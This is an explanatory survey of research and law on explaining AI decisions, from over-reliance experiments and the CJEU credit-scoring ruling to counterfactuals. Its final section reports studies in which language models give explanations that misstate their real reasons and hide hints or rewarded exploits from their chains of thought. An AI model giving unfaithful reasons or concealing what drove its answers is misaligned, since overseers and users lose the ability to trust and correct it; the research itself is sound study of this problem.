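The trust questionnaires gave more favorable results than the decisions did. People with the dashboard or either of the fixed chats found the AI more understandable and predictable than people with advice alone, but their ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. A participant's general inclination to trust technology, by contrast, affected every trust score.

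The interactivity in this experiment was not necessarily the kind Hoffman had in mind, because the assistant answered questions but did not find out what the user had misunderstood. A system that did so might still help. However, the experiment shows that letting people ask for more explanations is no safeguard against over-reliance.

### When explanations did help

Some experiments have had better results. Röber and her colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI. One group saw no explanations, another saw feature importance scores, and two saw counterfactual explanations. A point counterfactual gives a single alternative, for example that the bank's model would have accepted the translator if the debts had been €9,000. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as any amount between €4,000 and €9,000.

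In the first part of the experiment, participants saw a house's details, the AI's price estimate and any explanation assigned to their group. People given interval counterfactuals estimated the true price significantly better than people given no explanation. Importance scores and point counterfactuals did not significantly improve estimates.

In the second part, participants saw only the details and predicted both the true price and the AI's price. All four groups did about equally well. The intervals had helped people use a prediction they were shown, but they did not help people anticipate the next one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's readable model had done the reverse, helping people anticipate its predictions but not use them. Using a model's predictions and anticipating them are evidently separate skills, though both can be called "understanding the model".

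In the third part, participants chose whether to price each house themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. When the researchers hid three of the ten details, the difference disappeared, and all groups chose the AI more than half the time.

Röber and colleagues read the extra reliance as a sign of greater trust. That reliance may well have been sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But the groups differed only in the explanations they saw, and the quality of the AI was the same. A convincing explanation of a bad model might have raised reliance too, an effect the *JAMA* experiment was designed to detect. The comparison among the three types of explanation is less decisive than the comparison with no explanation, because the types did not differ significantly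 from one another.

### Showing doubt or keeping quiet

If people can't tell good advice from bad, the system could show how confident it is. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers with a score of 70% turn out to be right. With calibrated scores, the loan officer could accept advice scored at 95% and spend her time on the applications at 55%, without needing an explanation of how the model works.

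Calibration is an average, however, so a model can give accurate scores for patients overall and still be far too confident about a particular group. The biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80 would have given high ratings to the patients for whom those ratings were least informative, and a clinician who relied on them would have had no warning.

A system can also withhold its advice when it might be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. As in the *JAMA* experiment, the clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. Each saw three cases without AI, then six with it. In three of those six, the AI had made a doubtful prediction about at least one disease.

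About half the clinicians saw all the predictions. For the others, the software replaced doubtful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows the treatment decisions for the diseases in question. Undertreatment is the share of patients who had the disease but were not treated for it, and overtreatment is the share of patients who did not have the disease but were treated for it.

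| | Correct treatment | Overtreatment | Undertreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Doubtful predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Doubtful predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought overtreatment back to its normal level but left undertreatment about as high as if the clinicians had seen the wrong advice. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some of them still took a withheld prediction to mean the disease was absent, or that the diseases for which they saw a prediction came to mind more easily. In acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may be worse than treating unnecessarily.

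The test conditions favored the remedy because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, and the ones it missed would still mislead people.

Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. But the researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often doctors.

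### Making people decide first

Another remedy changes when people see the advice. If the officer has to assess an application before she sees the model's answer, she can't simply adopt it, and a disagreement may prompt her to look again. He and his co-authors report that Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with "cognitive forcing functions", program features that make people think before they accept advice.

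Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some support for this in their third experiment. Participants gave a price before they saw the model and could revise it afterwards. Those who could see the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. Perhaps they had noticed the extra bathrooms before the model's numbers distracted them. But this compares separate experiments, so other differences could have contributed.

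The loan study shows that deciding first is not enough to keep people from following wrong advice. All of its participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, including those with the GPT-4 assistant. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 89% of cases. An initial decision gives people something to compare with the advice, but a persuasive explanation can lead them to abandon that decision.

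Training is another option. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, a tutorial about an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. Like the note about unusual apartments, such a tutorial directs people to cases where the advice is likely to fail. For the biased pneumonia model, one sentence about patients over 80 would have given clinicians more to act on than the heat maps did, although somebody would first have had to discover the bias.

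### Relying on tests instead of explanations

Some critics conclude that users should rely on evidence that a system works instead of asking for explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* describes the argument that healthcare professionals care more about using information from trustworthy sources effectively than about fully understanding how it was produced. On this view, if a tool has proved accurate enough, its usefulness matters more than whether its results can be explained. Explanations may also lead clinicians to mistake a correlation the model has found for a cause.

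In 2021 Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis cite, described explanations that support decisions about individual patients as "a false hope". They argued that current methods were unlikely to do what people expected of them. The *JAMA* experiment, published two years later, fits that prediction.

Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanation with verification. Qualified experts in a field would test an AI system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, following set procedures, and certify the system if it performs well. Users could then rely on its verified performance without knowing how it works internally, but Afroogh and colleagues want technical experts to continue studying the system's internals.

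This approach is attractive because it measures what people need to know. The officer can read a table of the loan model's error rates for freelancers in a few seconds, and one team can do the testing for thousands of users.

But verification can catch only the faults that its test cases expose. The asthma rule would have passed a test on the pneumonia project's held-out patients, whereas people caught it by reading it. A verifier who doesn't know what a model relies on may not think of the test that would reveal such a fault.

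A second difficulty is that conditions change. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model looked fair on old applications, but in the live pilot it looked biased in the opposite direction from the original model. Verification therefore has to continue after a system goes into use, and someone has to find out which of its outputs were wrong. This isn't always possible. When the bank refuses the translator, it never finds out whether the refusal was a mistake.

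Test results also describe groups of cases, so a doctor who knows that a model is right for 80% of patients like hers still does not know whether it is right for this one. Explanations were meant to show whether it is, but in the experiments with clinicians they did not.

The two approaches are less opposed in practice than in debate. Jabbour, whose results are evidence against using explanations at the bedside, told The Hospitalist that researchers should validate models carefully to find biased behaviour before deployment. Explanations can suggest what to test during that validation. A developer who saw heat maps highlighting bone density could compare the model's errors for older and younger patients, and clinicians would not need to see the maps.

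### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Explanations can save users work, which is a better defence of them than the claim that they build understanding. Suppose a model gives an officer wrong advice on one application in five, and she loses 30 minutes later for each mistake she lets through. If she accepts all the advice unchecked, she loses an average of 6 minutes per application. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, accepting everything saves her time, however well she understands the system.

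Now suppose the explanation points to the invoice dates that led the model to record a period of unemployment, and she can compare them with the file in 2 minutes. Checking becomes worth her while, and she catches the errors that show up in the file. (The translator has more at stake than 30 minutes, but the officer's workload does not reflect that.)

This account helps explain several of the results. A heat map doesn't let a clinician quickly check whether a patient has pneumonia, so she still has to make the whole diagnosis herself. Regression coefficients gave people more to read but didn't make the price of an unusual apartment easier to verify. People could quickly confirm the note about the extra bathrooms, and it showed them where they needed to use their own judgement.

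On this view, designers should aim for explanations that lead readers to independent evidence that would reveal a mistake, even if those explanations are not complete or fully faithful accounts of the model. Fluency becomes a risk if it makes people feel they have checked an answer when they have only read the explanation. An experiment could test the idea directly by measuring how long people take to verify an answer with each type of explanation, and whether the types that shorten the check also reduce the acceptance of wrong advice.

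The benefit will vary with the task. A wrong sum or a misquoted contract is easy to confirm once somebody points it out, but in the clinicians' second experiment, several doctors had to review each patient's records afterwards to establish the true diagnosis. When a model forecasts whether a borrower will default in three years' time, an explanation can help the loan officer check the facts used in the forecast, but she cannot check the forecast itself when she makes her decision.

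## A refused phone contract in Vienna and the right to an explanation

In those experiments, the researchers provided the explanations. People turned down by a company often get none, and can demand one only if a law obliges the company to give it. In the European Union that law is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. For years lawyers disagreed about whether it contained a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, decided in February 2025 that it does, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

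### The customer and the credit agency

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, because she had failed an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, CJEU, 2025). The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to tell her about the logic behind the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had given CK a score and said it had applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The judges found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

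The ruling was final, but the company disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to act. The city refused because it thought the company had already done enough, and CK took the city to the Administrative Court of Vienna.

That court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert listed four items:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
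- the formula for the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everybody in their thirties gets the same points for age.

So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna judges had good reason to want a way to check the company's explanation. The information CK had received showed that she had very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. Either the company had explained a different score or its explanation was unfaithful, and CK could not find out which.

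The judges therefore asked the CJEU what information has to contain to be "meaningful" under the GDPR. They also asked whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if it included trade secrets or other people's data.

### When a credit score is a decision

The GDPR guarantees this information at least for automated decisions covered by its Article 22. Credit agencies had argued that they make no decisions, because they only calculate scores and their clients choose whom to accept. The CJEU suspended CK's case while it considered that argument in a German case.

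The German case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency gave her her score and a broad description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects her to a similar degree. The German court saw that SCHUFA's reading would leave OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

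The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by holding that the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. Article 22 therefore still covers the score even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

Whether the ruling applies still depends on how lenders use an agency's score. The agency may owe no explanation under this rule if its clients treat the score as one consideration among several, and an applicant will find it hard to learn how much weight her bank gave it.

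### The dispute over the GDPR

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017).

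Their argument relied on the placement of the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached", which appears only in recital 71. Recitals introduce an EU law and help judges interpret it, but they do not create duties by themselves. Article 22, which is binding, gives people the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation. Other articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Wachter and her co-authors took this to mean a general description of the system, which a company could write before making a decision about anyone.

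On their reading, Dun & Bradstreet could have told CK which kinds of data it used without telling her why she had failed. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view, requiring companies to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases. He points out that such weights can confuse people, because income may count for 50% in general while credit history decides a particular application.

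The CJEU rejected the narrow reading and held that the article on access to information gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in their own case. The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right, since a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. Wachter and her co-authors were correct that the recital is not binding, but the judges used it to interpret a binding article.

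### What counts as meaningful information

The judges compared translations of the GDPR, all of which have equal force. The information must be useful in the Dutch version and relevant in the Romanian, while the German and English words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges concluded that these meanings complement each other. To satisfy the law, a company's account must therefore be both intelligible and useful to the person, not merely accurate.

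The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the procedure the company used. The company can't refuse to explain the calculation on the grounds that it is too complex.

Handing over the algorithm does not fulfil this duty. The judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Even in full, the formula on the Vienna expert's list would not have been a sufficient explanation for CK. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but left that for the Vienna court to decide.

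The judges also said that CK has a right to see the profile that led to the refusal, and that the company must explain why it differed from the favourable score she had received. She can use her separate right of access to the underlying data to check whether they are correct. But the judges did not require the company to let customers verify an explanation for themselves, which was the purpose of the list of other scores.

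### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded access to personal data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because secrecy and access must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Secrecy can limit what the person is told, but it should not be a reason to withhold everything.

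This arrangement allows a test of faithfulness without publishing the model. An expert working for the court could apply the formula to CK's data and check whether the result matches the score the operator received. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case had no such access.

However, it only works if the authority has the expertise and willingness to look. The City of Vienna had accepted the company's answer even though a court had already found it inadequate. Weighing each case separately also takes time. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the CJEU does not decide the dispute itself, so the matter went back to Vienna more than five years after the ruling in CK's favour, and few people would go to that much trouble over €10 a month.

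### Counterfactual explanations

The judges' suggestion about changes in the data resembles a proposal in Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but they thought companies should offer one anyway, in a form an ordinary person could use. A counterfactual explanation should help that person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

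They set the problem up as a search for the smallest change that produces the result the person wanted. The software looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where

- x is the person's actual data;
- f is the model, so f(x′) is its output for the altered data;
- y′ is the output she wanted;
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and altered data;
- λ is a number that sets how much missing the target counts compared with the distance.

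If λ is small, the software can keep the distance low by barely changing anything, and the result stays a refusal. The software therefore raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = 2 × income − 10 × missed payments

with income in thousands of euros, and accepts anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns €28,000 and has missed two payments scores 56 − 20 = 36, so the lender refuses her. Since any score of 50 or more will do, the first part of the expression can count as zero once she passes, and the search comes down to finding the shortest distance.

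She would have passed with an income of €35,000, or with no missed payments, or with €30,000 and one missed payment. To say which change is smallest, the lender has to decide how many euros of income equal one missed payment. The last three columns of the table show the distance of each change under three such choices.

| Change | New score | €1,000 per missed payment | €3,000 | €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
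| Income of €35,000 | 50 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| No missed payments | 56 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Income of €30,000 and one missed payment | 50 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

In each column, the method would select the explanation with the lowest number, and that explanation differs from column to column. All three are true of the same refusal, and the lender chooses among them when it sets the scale.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested scaling each input by how much it typically varies from person to person, which would give the lender less freedom. But their measure, the median distance from the median value, is zero for missed payments if more than half of applicants have none. Scaling would then require dividing by zero, so somebody would have to pick another scale.

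The choice matters to the applicant. If she wants to know what to do next, the income figure is the most useful, because she can't undo last year's missed payments. If the lender's records are wrong and she has never missed a payment, she needs the explanation about missed payments. With only the income explanation, she would look for a better-paid job without knowing that the lender had counted missed payments. The income explanation would probably also fall short of the CJEU's requirement that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used.

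A lender might prefer it for that reason. The applicant supplied the income figure herself, so she is unlikely to dispute it. If a model also deducted points for something unlawful, such as ethnicity, a lender could still truthfully tell her that a higher income would have been enough.

One remedy, which Wachter and her co-authors favoured, is to give several counterfactuals. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) also describes semi-factuals, which name a change that would not have changed the decision. From a semi-factual, this applicant would learn that getting one of her two missed payments removed from the record is not enough, because it would raise her score only to 46.

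More statements also reveal more of the model. An applicant who knew that the score was a weighted sum could work out from the first and third rows of the table that one missed payment cancels out €5,000 of income, and from that the entire rule for who passes. A lender with a trade secret therefore has a reason to give only one counterfactual, though reconstructing a model with many inputs would take far more statements.

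An auditor can easily check a counterfactual by entering an income of €35,000 and seeing whether the applicant passes. The scores that LIME and SHAP produce have no equally direct test. But if the applicant passes, the check proves only that the counterfactual described the output correctly. It doesn't show how the model computed that output, or whether next year's model will give her the same result.

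### Rules beyond the GDPR

Other laws also give people reasons for a refusal, and they differ in what triggers the right.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision that significantly affects her | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
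| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment's logic and risks, and its effect on the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons |

Article 86 covers decisions in which a person plays a real part, such as when a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking and then rejects a candidate. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the article doesn't cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive will govern explanations there.

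It is less clear when anyone can use Article 86. In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review, those duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as employment and credit assessment. However, the amended timetable, reproduced in *Entry into Force and Application*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that nobody can invoke the right before December 2027.

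The Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. Its threshold is lower than the GDPR's because the assessment only has to involve automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid the directive by having an employee take the final decision. The consumer can also state her view and ask the lender to review the decision. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract with monthly payments for a continuing service is not a credit agreement.

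In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify the applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must state the main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It may not merely say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit agency's score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give her that score and the main factors that lowered it, and to name the agency.

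These notices are short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against them. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The applicant in the example might read "income" and "missed payments" and still not know that €7,000 more would have secured the loan.

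The commentary also lets the lender select the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose people who only just passed earned €30,000 on average, applicants as a whole earned €40,000, and both groups had missed one payment. Compared with people who only just passed, she scored 4 points fewer on income and 10 fewer on missed payments, so missed payments rank first. Compared with all applicants, she scored 24 fewer on income and the same 10 fewer on missed payments, so income ranks first. In a model with 30 factors, this choice could decide which ones appear in the notice.

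Lenders must give reasons even when they use a complex model. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give specific reasons. The agency has since withdrawn much of its older guidance on other matters, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

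### Górski's case for justification

These laws all assume that people can use an explanation of how a system reached its output, which Górski thinks is mostly untrue. He argues that developers invented explanation methods to improve their models, and that the results mean little to consumers, who need something they can act on. Companies that hand over such results comply with the law only on paper, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

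Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification is the reasons that support it. Intuition or mood may influence a judge, but the losing party receives reasons drawn from the law and the evidence. Górski thinks a technical explanation is roughly like a record of the judge's neurons, which nobody asks for.

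He compares a bank that buys a credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but they can't justify a ruling merely by citing the expert's conclusion. The bank should likewise set out the facts of the application and the legal and contractual rules that apply, and show how they lead to a refusal. The translator could then dispute any step, for example by showing that the bank had misapplied its own limit on debts.

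A justification can address whether it was right to use a factor, which no technical account can do. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances, and only so far as is necessary and proportionate. According to the Vienna expert, Dun & Bradstreet's factors included CK's address and sex. A perfectly faithful explanation might show that her address had lowered her score by 12 points, but not why an address should count against anybody.

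His evidence that technical explanations fail is weaker. In studies by him and others, people were unsure how to interpret text in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered to a classification, and tax lawyers found the explanations quite unlike the material they normally work with. But lawyers are not in the position of refused borrowers, and highlighted text is much harder to use than a sentence about income. Górski himself lists counterfactual methods and methods that recommend a course of action among the available techniques.

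To build justifications into software, Prajescu and Confalonieri favour computational argumentation, in which a program represents a case as arguments for and against a result, with rules for which argument prevails. In a loan decision, for example, a steady income might count in the applicant's favour and missed payments against, with a rule that missed payments outweigh income if there have been two in a year. The applicant could challenge either argument or the rule. The arguments are the real reasons for the decision if the program uses them to make it. But if a neural network makes the decision and another program composes the arguments afterwards, somebody has to test them like any other post-hoc explanation.

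### The case for technical explanation

That problem is the main weakness of Górski's proposal. A competent lawyer can write a convincing justification for nearly any refusal, including one that a model made on other grounds. CK had been told that her data were weighted equally and that her credit was very good. If the company had instead sent her a well-argued letter about the risks of lending to people in her position, she would have had something to argue with, but no more assurance that it described her case.

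The comparison with judges also leaves out what keeps judges honest about their reasons. A higher court can reconsider the case on the stated reasons, and later judges may have to follow them. When a bank writes a justification for a model's refusal, the justification doesn't change how the model assesses the next applicant. The bank's stated reasons constrain the model only if somebody checks that its decisions follow them, which takes technical work.

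Górski's plan for producing justifications depends on that work. He proposes that a language model could draft them from the details of the application and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. If the explanation methods are wrong about what the scoring model did, the justification will repeat the error.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues came closer to a division of labour in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). They derived requirements from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duty of company managers to check the advice they rely on. Each area required explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, and one of their main shortcomings was a lack of correctness. If they are right, replacing technical explanations with justifications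 would leave some of these legal needs unmet, and so would presenting unreliable technical explanations more clearly.

Under the CJEU's ruling, CK is entitled to a short account that she can use, and the formula can go to the court or the data protection authority, where an expert can test the account against it. For the applicant who scored 36, the lender could write that it had counted two missed payments, cite the lending rule that makes them relevant, and state that she would have passed without them. She can check the payments against her bank statements and challenge the rule. The expert can rerun the model with the payments removed and look for factors that the lender left out.

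## Language models that explain their own answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, what a self-driving car should do if it cannot stop in time and must either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should drive on. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 answered that the car should swerve.

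The men die in both answers. A preference for saving women fits both answers, but the stated principle fits only the first. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, behaved similarly on the same question. Two answers can't prove that gender was the real criterion, because language models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. But anyone who used the explanation to predict the second answer would have been wrong.

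In a self-explanation, the model that gives an answer also writes the reasons for it. Self-explanations need no extra software such as LIME or SHAP, and the user can ask follow-up questions. However, a model can easily produce them whether or not they are true. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models short descriptions of applicants, patients, borrowers and defendants, each with a decision already made, and asked for a justification. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision about the same person. Apart from four technical failures, the models justified both decisions every time.

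### Testing a self-explanation by its predictions

Mayne and colleagues measure faithfulness by simulatability, with language models making the predictions instead of a loan officer. Their test has five steps.

1. The reference model, which is the one under test, receives a case such as a patient's record. It answers a yes-or-no question about the case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related case, usually a real record from the same dataset that differs in one or two items.
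3. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first case, the reference model's answer and the related case. It predicts the reference model's answer to the related case.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The reference model answers the related case, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

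NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ is its accuracy with them. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have closed 9 of the 30 percentage points that separated the predictor from a perfect score, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative one means the predictor would have done better without them.

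The researchers took related cases from real records to avoid impossible people. An earlier method had generated a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Six of the seven datasets were tables of records on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, contained dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases.

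Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, averaging the results over five predictors, and found that explanations from all 18 helped. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest model to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2 it was 34.7%, with accuracy rising from 72.5% to 82.1%. Larger models did better within one family of open models, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives inconsistent answers. The researchers estimated this effect for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly. For one of them, Qwen 3 32B, most of the shortfall had other causes, since a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that the explanations achieved.

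The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. One of those models was Gemma 3 4B, which had the highest average gain of all 18.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little harsh, since the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, although the prediction changed when those details did. Across the income dataset, however, misleading explanations were more likely when education and occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. The models seem to have struggled to describe how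 they used relevant facts more than they tended to hide their use of sensitive ones.

A predictable model can still be wrong. On the six datasets with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right about two thirds of the time. Across all models, explanations were more helpful for predicting a model's answers when the model had expressed high confidence, but its high-confidence answers were right no more often than its other answers. A loan officer who read a confident explanation could therefore better predict the model's next answer, but the model's confidence would not be a reason to accept the current one.

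### Explanations borrowed from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help a predictor, regardless of its source. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Explanations from other families |
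|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were more useful in every family, even when the substitute explanation came from a stronger model. The researchers conclude that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks. The Gemma results support this, because those models do not write out their reasoning before answering and so could not have summarised it.

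But a model's own explanations have only a small advantage. Explanations borrowed from other models, which had no access to the model being predicted, produced roughly 90% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for the same answer, and these help because different models judge such cases in similar ways.

Part of the benefit may come from explanations making the first answer sound firm, rather than from the reasons they give. Without explanations, the predictors forecast a change of answer too often. One predictor wrongly forecast a change in 35% of the cases where the reference model had kept its answer, but in only 18% when given the explanations.

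### People gain less than models do

The predictors in these tests were all language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, with much less encouraging results. Twenty-eight volunteers read general-knowledge questions in the style of "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", each with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

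The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the explanations closed about 5% of the gap. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, a pattern also seen in the experiments on over-reliance.

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's score by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. These gains probably overstate how much the models learned, because the models could decline to guess. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, which is worse than chance, so some of its improvement may have come from answering more often.

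Models were also poor substitutes for people. On questions both attempted, the model judge made the same prediction as the volunteer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Mayne and colleagues' results therefore show that self-explanations contain usable information, but they do not show that a human reader would extract it.

Other differences between the studies may matter. Hong and Roth tested older models, and they altered the wording or assumptions of a question instead of drawing on real records. When a model gives high blood sugar as the reason for a diagnosis, the reader can look for high blood sugar in the next patient, but an explanation of a trivia answer may have no bearing on the next question. The volunteers did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the next question, but other explanations could mislead them. One volunteer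 read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Another kind of experiment adds something to the question to influence the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and others did this in 2023, for instance by including an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the models' answers moved towards the suggestion, but their explanations did not mention it. Veldanda reports that, in the same work, models also gave answers that followed a social stereotype and justified them on other grounds.

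The explanations in Turpin's experiments were chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Those models wrote one because the prompt asked for it. Developers have since trained reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and these models write long chains of thought without being asked. If nobody grades the reasoning itself, training puts less pressure on the model to make it look good, so one might hope that it would show more accurately how the model reached its answer.

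In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to that answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they used them more but disclosed this in under 2% of cases.

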